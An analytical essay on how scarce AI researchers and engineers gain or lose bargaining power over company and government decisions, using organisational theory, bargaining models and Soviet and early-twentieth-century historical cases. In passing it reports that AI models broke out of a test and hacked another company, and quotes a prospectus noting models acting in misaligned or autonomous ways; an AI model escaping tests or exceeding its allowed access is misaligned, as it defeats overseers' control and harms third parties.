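# How Scarce Technical Experts Gain and Lose Influence over AI Governance

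## Who the technical staff are and what they try to influence

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on a small number of researchers and engineers to build these models, but other people mostly decide what happens to the models afterwards. In July 2026, for example, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if needed. On the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described rival companies' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

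The question of how people with rare skills gain and lose a say in such decisions is older than AI. Governments faced it in the twentieth century, when they needed physicists to build nuclear weapons. Here, "technical staff" means researchers and engineers whose work an AI company or a government programme needs to build or assess its systems.

The number of these experts depends on what counts as building a model. Brookings' *Researchers United*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had grown. Mediafax's *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe*, a Romanian summary of a Euronews analysis, puts it at a few hundred. Neither explains how the estimate was made, and both seem to count only people who could lead the work.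 Many more people run the computing clusters, write the training software and test the results. A reasonable guess for that wider group is a few thousand across the industry. Company headcounts do not settle the question. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, but that figure covers the whole workforce, including lawyers and salespeople.

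### The groups

Press accounts tend to treat "researchers" or "employees" as one party. Their positions differ a good deal.

Capabilities researchers work mainly on making models more capable. They are the hardest staff to replace, and rival companies compete to hire them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that this competition drove pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. When one of these researchers leaves, the company's progress slows and a competitor's may speed up.

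Safety researchers work mainly to find, measure or reduce the dangers of models. Their departure does not slow the next model as directly, so their influence depends more on what they know and who will listen to them. People disagree about whether this gives them any bargaining power. In the debate around *ai safety has 12 months left*, a LessWrong post, one contributor called the claim that safety researchers have none "really, really false". The two groups also overlap, because a company can hardly sell a model that ignores its instructions, so some work on control is also work on the product.

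Other engineers keep the computing hardware running. The Brookings essay describes teams that manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and know in detail how the hardware behaves. A company can probably replace any one of these engineers sooner than it can replace a leading researcher, but it could not train a model if they all stopped working.

Contractors may rate a model's answers, write training examples or test it for dangerous behaviour while another firm pays them. An AI company can drop them by letting a contract lapse, without the publicity of a dismissal. They also have less access to the meetings and message channels where employees argue with management. Curi's account of staff influence at OpenAI and Anthropic does not include contractors.

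Research leaders who are also executives are the group most likely to distort an assessment of staff influence. Counting them as staff overstates what staff can do, because when a chief scientist gets his way, the outcome may reflect what management already wanted. The signatories of the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), include OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, a vice-president at Google and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, as well as people whose title is "member of technical staff". According to The Next Web, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." The retort has some force against Amodei, though he would reply that rivals would carry on, but almost none against an engineer with no seat in management.

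Some government experts build things for the state, as weapons physicists did, and others assess what companies build, as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute do. Both groups are closer to lawmaking than company employees are. A weapons physicist may have no other lawful employer for the same work, but someone who tests AI models for a government can take that skill to a company.

### The decisions at stake

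Staff have tried to affect six kinds of decision in particular. The examples illustrate each kind, but staff did not get their way in every case.

- Releasing a model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a debate inside both companies about whether to stop offering future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use.
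- Pausing training. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.
- Accepting military customers. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempt in 2026 to reach a deal with the Pentagon, Curi reports.
- Admitting outside evaluators, that is, independent people who test models and check a company's precautions. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as accepting evaluators who work inside the company, while refusing to slow down unless the rest of the industry does so too.
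- Publishing risks. The same prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, by the count in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. One is that Anthropic's models have behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". US law requires companies that sell shares to disclose material risks, so staff pressure need not explain this example at all.
- Lobbying on law. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a very late stage, a bill on independent audits in California (both from Curi's account).

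Technical staff have more influence over some of these decisions than others. Training requires researchers, so their refusal to work affects it directly. Because lobbying doesn't require them, staff who object to a political donation have to persuade the company or threaten to withhold something else. Staff can also win on one decision without reducing the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is correct if the company's own use of the model is part of the risk.

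Technical staff also don't always use their influence to promote caution. According to the Brookings essay, employees are likely to care more than executives about risk, partly because they have less incentive to maximise the value of the company's stock. The share awards of 2026 make that harder to believe. Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of about $98 billion at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK, and people who hold such options gain when the company grows. Even those who signed the July statement are divided. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panic. Staff who threaten to leave can also push the company to move faster,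 for example when a capabilities researcher demands more computing power rather than a delayed release.

### Being needed, being believed, being authorised

Much imprecise discussion of researchers' "power" comes from confusing being needed by a company, being persuasive, and having a vote in decisions. Managers can ignore warnings from an expert the company needs, and an expert can convince everyone without having a vote.

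A company needs an expert when it cannot easily get the same work elsewhere. High pay is decent evidence of that need, but little indication of whether executives accept what the expert tells them about danger. Employees at several frontier companies, who were still being paid to build and test the models, told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Technical staff can also have influence because people believe them, and this influence can outlast the job. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He no longer had work to withhold, but his words set off messages of agreement inside Anthropic and discussion at OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to an Irish Times article first published by the New York Times. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, called the wider outpouring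 "a wake-up call". Companies also prefer to explain staff influence this way. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that there was much internal debate, but that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy positions. On that account, staff influence policy by reporting what they see in the technology rather than by bargaining.

A company's legal documents determine who has formal authority. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees receive a class of stock that can vote "only on certain limited matters". Four founders are enough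 to decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint. At least five of the seven had signed the July statement, so the signatories included enough founders to decide such issues, as well as people with almost no vote.

The employees' stock gives them a little authority. thezvi reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. But employees can use this power only alongside the founders, so it doesn't help those who disagree with them. The Brookings essay's account of day-to-day decisions is about right. There may be no employee who can stop a release alone, and the leaders control the budgets, which can run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more for one model.

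### The terms of the bargain

Suppose a researcher wants her company to let outsiders test a model before its release, and the company would rather not. Her leverage depends on how much the company would lose if she withdrew her cooperation, and how much she would lose herself. If her departure would delay the model by three months, she has something to bargain with. But if she would also forfeit a fortune in unvested shares, she may not be willing to leave, and the company may guess this.

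A technical expert's outside option is what she gets if she and the company do not agree: a job at a rival, a university post, or very little. The company's outside option is the best replacement it can hire. Her substitutability is how easily the company can replace her work. Even if she is brilliant, her position is weaker when a colleague or a machine could quickly take over.

The economist Albert Hirschman used the terms "exit" and "voice" for the two responses open to a dissatisfied member of an organisation. Exit means leaving, while voice means trying to change the organisation from within by argument, complaint or protest. The threat of exit can strengthen voice, but a person who has left can no longer vote on a team's plans or refuse a task. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced an organisation for concerned AI workers in September 2026, she acknowledged that many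 were asking whether to leave. She encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", as quoted in The Irish Times.

If the company admits the testers to keep her, it makes a concession, which is a change of policy that an employer or government makes to keep its experts' cooperation. But once she has finished the model, the company may no longer need her, and it will have less reason to keep its word. This is the commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the other side will have no reason to keep later. *ai safety has 12 months left* applies this problem to the whole industry. It predicts that companies will turn from appeasing researchers to enriching shareholders once capital does the work that labour does now.

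### How to tell whether staff changed anything

A claim that staff influenced a decision needs evidence that someone with authority changed a decision or dropped a plan, that the change came after staff acted, and that other causes can be ruled out or, more often, given their due weight.

A donation planned by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a fair test of the method. He had planned to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, but scrapped the plan after some researchers openly criticised the group. The change followed the criticism, but other causes are harder to rule out. Curi's sources close to the companies say that executives were also responding to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after safety incidents, and that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable. Employees who claim credit for OpenAI's friendlier approach to lawmakers have an obvious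 interest in doing so. Their account is slightly supported by a source close to the Trump administration, who had no wish to flatter them and complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Staff pressure probably contributed to the dropped donation, because the complaint was specific and matched the outcome. The evidence that it led to support for the state bills is weaker, because a company might well have backed them just to shape rules it expected anyway.

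Timing is the easiest part of a claim of influence to establish and the easiest to overrate. Coxon announced his resignation on a Tuesday, and by Saturday Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. But Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable way to pause. Both men were also reacting to an event in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The resignation may have hastened the essay, but Amodei held that opinion before Coxon resigned.

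The companies can be compared because they all faced that shock at once. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all signed the July statement. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the same day that developers might have to pace themselves. Each company's response matched its leaders' views, which suggests that signatures alone did not move an unwilling chief executive. The comparison would be stronger if we knew how many employees signed at each company and how much the company stood to lose if they left.

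The method misses one sort of influence. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Executives who believe this will drop some plans before anybody objects, leaving no protest or reversal for an outsider to find. Private records or candid testimony might reveal such cases. Without such evidence, a count of visible victories understates scarce experts' influence, while the experts' own recollections are likely to overstate it.

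## How dependence on experts turns into bargaining power

Executives who drop a plan because they expect their researchers to object are giving way to a power that nobody has exercised. The American sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined power in a way that covers such cases. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Its size depends on B:

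power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A grows with how much B wants something that A controls. It shrinks with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, allowing for whatever B would have to give up to switch. Emerson didn't claim to know exactly how these two factors combine.

A company and a researcher each have power over the other because each depends on the other. The company wants a better model, and few other people can build one. The researcher needs her pay and computing hardware that no individual could afford. Emerson called the difference between their levels of dependence the power advantage. If both depend on each other heavily and about equally, each can make the other do a good deal, but neither has an advantage. A researcher's power also varies with whom she is dealing with, so she may have a lot of power over her employer and little over a government.

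Emerson wondered whether people value physicists above plumbers because physicists contribute more to society or because they are harder to replace. His theory puts great weight on how hard someone is to replace.

He listed four ways the weaker side can correct an imbalance: care less about what the stronger side provides, find another source, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or close off the stronger side's alternatives. A company that relies too much on one researcher could give up her project, train other people to do her work, raise her pay and status, or agree with its rivals that none of them will hire her, which is usually illegal under American antitrust law. Workers close off an employer's alternatives by acting together, as in a trade union.

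Giving an expert a grand title or a seat on a committee may be a way to keep them without changing any policy. Emerson observed that many people value prestige highly and that it is easy to give. He thought groups give it to their most valued members because those members depend least on the group and would otherwise be the first to leave. Hirschman later examined this problem in companies.

### Repairmen and departments

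The French sociologist Michel Crozier found an unusually clear case of dependence in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, which he described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Rules governed nearly everything there. Seniority, for instance, decided which machine a worker operated. The breakdown of a machine was the one serious event that could not be predicted by rule, and only the maintenance workers could repair it. Each workshop had about a dozen of these highly skilled workers, who had passed difficult tests to get the job. While a machine stood idle, its operators fell behind and could do nothing about it. The operators' supervisors did not understand the repairs well enough to give the maintenance workers orders.

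The maintenance workers took care to keep things this way. They did not explain repairs to the operators, and the blueprints and written instructions had disappeared from the plants. Their power gave them independence and deference in the workshop, but the state still decided what the monopoly sold and at what price.

Crozier concluded that experts in general gain power by handling what others find unpredictable. They lose that power when they handle it well enough to write down a method, because others can then follow the method without them. Experts therefore have power mainly where knowledge is still new. For example, an AI researcher who documents her training methods thoroughly, as part of her job, makes herself easier to replace.

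Hickson, Hinings and colleagues at the University of Alberta developed Crozier's observation into a theory about departments. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), they traced a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how central it is, and how hard it is to replace. Facing uncertainty does not by itself give a department power. A sales department in a volatile market gains power by bringing in steady orders, but not if market changes surprise it as much as everyone else. Centrality depends on how many other departments rely on the work and how soon the organisation would stop without it.

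In AI companies, experts' bargaining power depends a good deal on how quickly their absence would disrupt work. If the engineers who run the computing clusters walked out, training could stop within days. Capabilities researchers are harder to replace, but if they left, the company could keep selling its existing models, perhaps for months, and use that income to look for replacements.

Hinings and colleagues tested the theory in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). They studied 28 departments in seven breweries and packaging factories, chosen because each had the same simple structure of engineering, marketing, production and accounting. They measured power and its supposed causes with interviews and questionnaires. Coping with uncertainty was the best predictor of a department's power, and it predicted power better when combined with centrality and low substitutability.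 In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalled the results as clear and easy to explain, but said the original paper had mostly put the intuitively obvious into a usable form.

Later tests gave weaker or partial support. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. According to ScienceGate's summary, Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman studied 27 units of small health clinics in 1988 and again found that units which coped with uncertainty had more power. Some of this research relies on opinion. Dulz (1976), in *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit Power*, found that people in twelve firms saw the most critical department as the most powerful, but they may have called it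 powerful only because they thought it was vital.

A larger problem in applying the theory to AI governance is that Hickson and colleagues deliberately compared departments with one another rather than studying the power of superiors over subordinates. A department can have more power than every other department and still have no say in whether the company takes a military contract. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory is still open to an older complaint that such models neglect how people in organisations actually use power. Management usually decides which uncertainties matter to the organisation. If executives do not regard the danger of a model as a pressing problem, safety researchers gain little by being good at measuring it.

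### Indispensable people who did not rule

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, that being indispensable does not confer power. If it did, slaves would have ruled the societies that lived off their labour. He made the same point about industrial workers, whose economic importance some socialists took as a measure of their political strength, and about the growing number of state officials.

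Weber's objection holds against anyone who infers power from scarcity alone. Even if only an estimated few hundred people can lead the building of a frontier model, it does not follow that any of them can change a decision. But his example of slaves is consistent with Emerson's rule, which counts dependence on both sides. Masters depended on slaves, but slaves depended on their masters for food and often for their lives, and had no lawful way to leave. Weber's factory workers had a different problem. Industry needed workers as a class, but an owner could usually do without any particular one, so workers had to act together to use their collective importance.

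In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that engineers could use industry's dependence on them to take control of it. He thought owners did not understand the industrial system well enough to run it and were holding back its output for profit. Technical specialists made up only a tiny fraction of one per cent of the population, but he believed that a strike by them would quickly bring down the existing order because the system's parts had become so dependent on each other. A council of experts, which he called a "soviet of technicians", could then manage industry.

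The engineers never tried. Veblen partly expected this, and he described them as docile, well fed and fairly content with what the owners allowed them. They also had a reasonable prospect of becoming managers themselves, which gave them little reason to abolish management. Edwin Layton's history *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) describes how promotion took successful engineers into business and how business interests influenced their professional societies.

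They also had no organisation capable of calling a strike. In New York, Veblen helped found the Technical Alliance, whose members included a chemist, an architect, a forester and a statistician. According to The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, they wrote reports about waste in American industry and agreed that capitalism was inefficient, but on little else. The group had no plan for gaining power and had disbanded by 1921, as the start of an economic boom made the public less interested in its complaints.

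During the Depression its ideas returned as a mass movement called technocracy, led by Howard Scott, who had few scientific credentials. The Brooklyn Rail puts the movement's membership in the hundreds of thousands by the late 1930s, but few members were engineers or scientists, so a strike by them would not have stopped a power station. Most of the working engineers who could have stopped one did not join.

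Technicians who stopped a railway by striking could make demands, but they would still need the train crews to run it. Veblen acknowledged that his technicians would need the support of workers in transport and other basic industries, as well as the tolerance of the public, but he did not convincingly explain how they would get either.

### Dividing what cooperation produces

Economists have put numbers on the kind of dependence that Emerson described. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two people should divide the gains from an agreement when each can refuse. Suppose a researcher and a company together produce a value V. Without an agreement she would get r and the company would get c, their outside options. The joint surplus is V − r − c, the amount by which agreement beats disagreement. When the parties can divide V freely in money and are otherwise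 in the same position, Nash's solution gives each of them their outside option plus half the surplus:

researcher's share = r + ½(V − r − c)

company's share = c + ½(V − r − c)

Nash derived this from conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. For example, no other available settlement should make both parties better off, and parties in identical positions should gain equally. He proved that the only rule satisfying all his conditions is to choose the settlement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. If one side is more patient or more skilled at bargaining, economists often replace the half with a larger or smaller fraction.

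Suppose the expert and the company together produce V = $10 million a year, her best rival offer is $3 million, and the company would make $5 million with its best replacement. The surplus is $2 million, and splitting it equally gives her $4 million and the company $6 million. If a better replacement raises the company's outside option to $7 million, the surplus disappears and her pay falls to the $3 million a rival would offer, even though she is as good at her job as before.

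The formula doesn't specify what form her share of the value takes. If she would accept $1 million in place of outside testing of the model, and the testing would cost the company $3 million, paying her is cheaper. A company can therefore become very dependent on its researchers, pay them enormous sums and change no policies. Money works less well on someone who is already rich or who thinks the model could kill people. It also works poorly when hundreds of staff want the same change, because the company would have to pay each of them, while one policy could satisfy them all.

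A company also has to bargain with many people at once. Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel modelled this in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996). In their model, the firm negotiates with each worker separately, either side can reopen a contract before production begins, and the firm cannot immediately replace anyone who leaves. If one worker leaves, the firm loses her output and must renegotiate with the others, who can ask for more because there are fewer of them. She can therefore negotiate higher pay than the loss of her own output alone would justify. The firm has a reason to hire more people than it would if wages were fixed, because losing any one of them then does less damage.

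### A company with a hundred researchers

A hypothetical company illustrates the difference between individual and collective leverage. Suppose it starts with 100 researchers, and its value with n researchers is 100 times the square root of n/100. It is worth 100 with everyone at work, and each departure lowers its value by more than the one before.

One departure reduces the value by about 0.5, to 99.5. Fifty departures reduce it by about 29.3, to 70.7, a loss more than fifty times as large. The table also gives the losses when the company can replace half of the missing work by hiring new people or asking others to follow the leavers' written methods.

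| Researchers who leave | Loss with no replacement | Loss if the company replaces half the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| 38 | 21.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 13.4 |

Suppose the staff want the company to let outsiders test each model before its release, which would cost the company 10. If 19 people would leave over a refusal, 81 would remain. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the company would lose exactly 10 and be indifferent between agreeing and refusing. It should agree only if more than 19 would leave. If it can replace half the lost work, 38 departures do as much damage as 19 did before, so it should agree only if more than 38 would leave.

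The same company illustrates Stole and Zwiebel's point about pay. Assume nobody has outside income, the company cannot replace anyone, and bargainers split gains equally. If the company negotiated with each researcher as if the other 99 contracts were fixed, each would get half of 0.5, and the whole staff would get about 25. Under Stole and Zwiebel's rules, where a departure reopens every contract, the staff would get about 33.5 in total. If all 100 negotiated together and could withdraw all their work, they would get 50.

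These results depend on the square-root assumption. If every researcher added 1 to the company's value, fifty departures would reduce that value by only fifty times as much as one, and it would take more than ten departures to justify the concession. If three people held knowledge that nobody else had, the company might have to listen to those three and could ignore the rest. Nobody outside the frontier AI companies has good evidence about which case is most accurate, and the answer probably differs between teams.

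Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI companies at the time were in a weak bargaining position with their staff because replacements were hard to find and a skeleton crew could not keep the work going. He thought the staff's bargaining power might decline, because universities were training more people and companies that moved from research towards routine implementation might need less skill.

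### Why the threat is often worth less

The hundred researchers in the example lose nothing by leaving. Real ones may forfeit unvested shares, access to large computing clusters and, for some, the right to remain in the country. Suppose each researcher who leaves loses 0.2. If twenty leave, they lose 4 in total and the company loses 10.6, so the group is in a strong position. But each member has much less reason to join the threat. If twenty others are certain to leave over a refusal, the company should concede anyway, and a twenty-first would risk her shares for nothing. If only five would leave, joining them is futile. Each researcher would prefer the others to make the threat, and if enough of them reason this way, nobody makes it. A pledge that takes effect only after twenty people have signed reduces the risk of leaving in a group too small to matter, though it still leaves people hoping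 that others will sign first.

Belfield cites a British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally. This makes threats to resign somewhat more believable, but the survey was small, and people who leave for several reasons may remember the one that reflects best on them.

The company also has to estimate how likely staff are to follow through on a threat to leave. If it thinks fifty people will leave with probability p and nobody will leave otherwise, its expected loss from refusing is 29.3 times p. The concession is worth making only when p is above about 34%. Fifty people can therefore win the concession if management thinks there is a 50% chance they will leave, but not if it thinks the chance is 25%.

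A researcher's threat to quit unless the company tests its models is hard to make credible, because it is useful only if the company gives in before she leaves. Once the company has refused, quitting will not get the models tested, except perhaps by setting an example for next time, and she still loses her shares. Management can therefore expect her to stay and complain. Game theorists similarly argue that an outside option, such as a job offer, should not move the company if she would prefer her present job even after the refusal. Threats carry the most weight when they come from people who would rather leave than work under the policy.

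Staff may also disagree about the policy. Suppose 30 researchers would leave if the company refused outside testing, at a cost of 16.3. The concession costs 10, so the company should agree. But suppose 13 other researchers dislike delays so much that they would leave if it agreed. Losing them would cost 6.7, raising the total cost of agreeing to 16.7, so the company should now refuse. Such opposition is plausible because many technical staff at AI companies joined to build powerful models quickly.

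### Promises that outlast the need

Even when staff win, they have usually won a promise about the future. The commitment problem can undo that promise without anyone having lied.

Suppose that 25 researchers at the company will leave unless it accepts outside testing. While they are still building the model, nobody can replace them, and their departure would cost 13.4. The company sincerely promises to accept testing, which would cost 10. A year later the model is finished, the methods are written down, and new staff can do half of the old researchers' work. The same 25 departures would now cost only 6.5. Testing still costs 10, so the company is better off dropping it and letting the researchers leave.

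Researchers who expect this will discount the promise from the start. They may ask for something immediate instead, such as money, or leave while their departure would still harm the company. That can be worse for the company too, which would rather give up 10 than lose 13.4. If a company cannot bind itself to its promises, it may lose people it could have kept on terms both sides wanted.

Staff also have trouble making credible promises. After winning outside testing this year, they cannot easily assure executives that they won't make another threat next year over military contracts. Executives who fear a series of demands may refuse the first one even when it is easy to meet.

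Concern for its reputation gives a company some incentive to keep its promises to researchers, because breaking them would make it harder to recruit others. But this incentive weakens when the company expects to need fewer experts, which is also when the original researchers have little leverage left and most need those promises to hold.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson applied this reasoning to nineteenth-century Europe in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). Elites facing a threat of revolution could promise to share their wealth, but the crowds knew the elites could break that promise once the unrest ended. The elites gave them the vote instead, which let poorer citizens influence taxes and spending for years after the threat had passed. Historians still argue about how much the fear of revolution explains these reforms, but the mechanism applies to any group whose strength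 is likely to fade.

A rule written into law or into a company's structure adds a cost to reversing a decision. Suppose that to drop the outside tests, the company must now amend its founding documents, fight a lawsuit and explain itself to a regulator, at a total cost of 5. Ending the tests still saves 10, but with the loss of 6.5 from the departing researchers it now costs 11.5, so the company keeps the tests. The rule works here without being impossible to change, but the researchers' remaining leverage accounts for more than half of the cost. If they had no leverage left, ending the tests would cost only 5 and the company would drop them.

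A law also brings in courts and regulators, who never depended on the researchers and can require the tests after every researcher who asked for them has left. It shifts the burden of organising from staff to the company, which has to find the votes for repeal. With only an informal promise, staff must notice that the company has stopped testing and mount a new threat.

Emerson distinguished power from authority, which he described as power that a group supports and limits to certain uses. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. A testing team with a written right to delay a release would have authority in this sense. It could use that right without threatening to resign, but the right would give it no say over lobbying or military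 customers, no matter how much the company needed its members.

How long such a right lasts depends on who can remove it. If the chief executive can change the rule alone, it is little better than a promise. A rule is harder to remove if changing it requires an independent board's consent, and a statute is harder still because the company cannot repeal it itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is somewhere between a promise and a statute. A concession that staff secured through the trust would survive their departure, but if thezvi is right about the power to overrule the trust, it might not survive opposition from both the founders and the remaining employees.

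## Why indispensable Soviet physicists got protection but little say in policy

The experts discussed so far were all free to refuse a bargain and go home. Soviet experts had a much worse alternative, because the state owned the laboratories and factories, decided who could leave the country, and could imprison or shoot people who displeased it.

Under the bargaining formula, an expert's share falls when her alternative gets worse. In the earlier example, an expert with a $3 million offer from a rival got $4 million of the $10 million that she and her employer produced together. Now suppose her alternative is a labour camp, which she counts as a loss of $5 million, while the employer could still make $5 million without her. Her share becomes −5 + ½(10 + 5 − 5), which is zero, and the employer keeps the whole $10 million even though it needs her as much as before. An AI company can't make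 a researcher's alternative this bad, although a researcher whose visa depends on her job faces a mild version of the problem.

Soviet leaders paid their best physicists well because frightened people can keep their ideas to themselves, and officials who don't understand the work can't easily tell when this happens. The leaders learned this only after a decade of treating engineers much worse.

### Engineers who wanted to help plan

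Peter Palchinsky was a prominent engineer who advised the Soviet government on its early industrial projects. He objected that the authorities only asked engineers to solve technical problems, and he thought engineers should also suggest where industry should develop and in what form (Loren Graham, *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer*, 1993, quoted in Saint-Andre, *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III*). He pressed for a thorough study of each project's economic and human costs and of the alternatives, while the party wanted people to carry out its orders (*Why The Soviet Union Died*, American Heritage, 2025, a short review of Graham's book).

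The Soviet state persecuted engineers even though it had far too few of them. In the Shakhty trial of 1928, prosecutors accused 53 engineers and managers of sabotaging coal mines for foreign powers and former owners. The state executed five of them. Over the next four years, the police arrested between 2,000 and 7,000 engineers. They had arrested Palchinsky in 1928, and he was shot in 1929 without a public trial.

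At the Industrial Party trial of 1930, eight senior specialists confessed to leading a secret party that had planned to overthrow the government. Historians regard the party as a police invention. *Wreckers On Trial* (2022), an online copy of a pro-Soviet account from the time, says that earlier trials had dealt with conspiracy, spying and sabotage in factories and mines. The new charge was "planned wrecking", or deliberately drawing up economic plans that would hold the country back. Prosecutors had made a crime of the planning work that Palchinsky wanted engineers to do, and they posthumously named him as one of the plot's leaders.

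Kendall Bailes, in *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin* (1978), connected the trials to a struggle inside the party. Many senior engineers, like Stalin's moderate opponents, preferred slower, more balanced growth, and engineers who supplied those opponents with arguments were a political danger. If Bailes is right, the engineers' usefulness made them more of a target, because their knowledge mattered to the choice of policy and they had no organisation or legal right to defend themselves with.

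The government also made technical experts easier to replace by quickly training a very large new technical elite, favouring workers and party members. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, who later ran the country, both took engineering degrees in the 1930s. Foreign firms filled some of the gap in the meantime. Ford agreed in 1929 to help open car plants in Nizhny Novgorod and Moscow, according to ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society. The new Soviet engineers had a narrow education. Graham's book mentions that he once met a woman with a degree in "ball-bearings for paper mills", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*. Someone with that training could do a necessary job but was poorly prepared to argue about where to build a dam.

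The state's dependence on specialists eventually restrained the terror. In June 1931, with industry struggling, Stalin told officials to treat the older specialists with more care. The police had arrested the physicist Piotr Lazarev that March and then exiled him. By 1932 he was back in research, though at other institutes because the authorities had closed his own. Specialists could work again, but engineers did not regain their claim to a say in planning.

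### Expertise under guard

A state that depends on an engineer has reason to hesitate before executing him, because it would lose his work. Prison design bureaus let the Soviet state punish engineers while keeping much of their work. The police had set up the first bureaus by 1930, and prisoners in them designed a fighter aircraft that went into production. Leonid Ramzin, the chief defendant at the Industrial Party trial, continued developing a new kind of boiler as a prisoner and won a Stalin Prize for it in 1943.

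The best-known case is Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer. The police arrested him in 1937 and put him in charge of a bureau of fellow prisoners, where he designed the bomber later called the Tu-2. They released him in 1941. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked under him in the bureau after surviving a labour camp in the far east. The prisoners got better food than camp inmates and could hope for release if the aircraft flew. They could ask for tools and colleagues, because those served the design, but they had no influence on what the air force did with the aircraft.

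Nuclear physics was harder to supervise than aircraft design, where guards could keep a man at his drawing board and a test flight would show whether his aircraft worked. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, took charge of the bomb project in late 1944 and did not understand it. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Beria was shown a piece of plutonium and asked how he could know what it was. When a physicist pointed out that it was warm, Beria replied that someone could have heated it. The physicist invited him to stay all night and see that it did not cool, and Beria walked off.

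Like the maintenance workers in Crozier's tobacco factories, the physicists had expertise that their superiors couldn't check themselves. They used the influence this gave them mainly to do their work and protect one another.

### What the bomb bought

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin made building a Soviet atomic bomb the state's first priority. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the project in some way, most of them in mining and construction. A government decree of March 1946 raised salaries and privileges for scientists in general, and Stalin thought the country could afford houses and cars for several thousand of them even after a ruinous war.

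Being indispensable also protected individual physicists. Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, was Jewish, had taken his doctorate in Cambridge and had a mother living in Jerusalem, any of which could have ended his career. At a banquet, a secret police official told him that many people wrote letters denouncing him, but that the official believed none of them. When party inspectors complained that Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the laboratory, had defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler. Beria asked whether he really did, and then left Altshuler alone. Holloway judges that Beria protected Jewish scientists because they were useful, and would have stopped if they no longer were.

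Physicists told a story that Beria had listed their punishments in case the first bomb test failed, and that when it succeeded he gave the highest honour to those he had marked for execution. Nobody has found the list, and Holloway doubts it existed, so the story is better evidence of how the physicists saw their position than of what Beria did.

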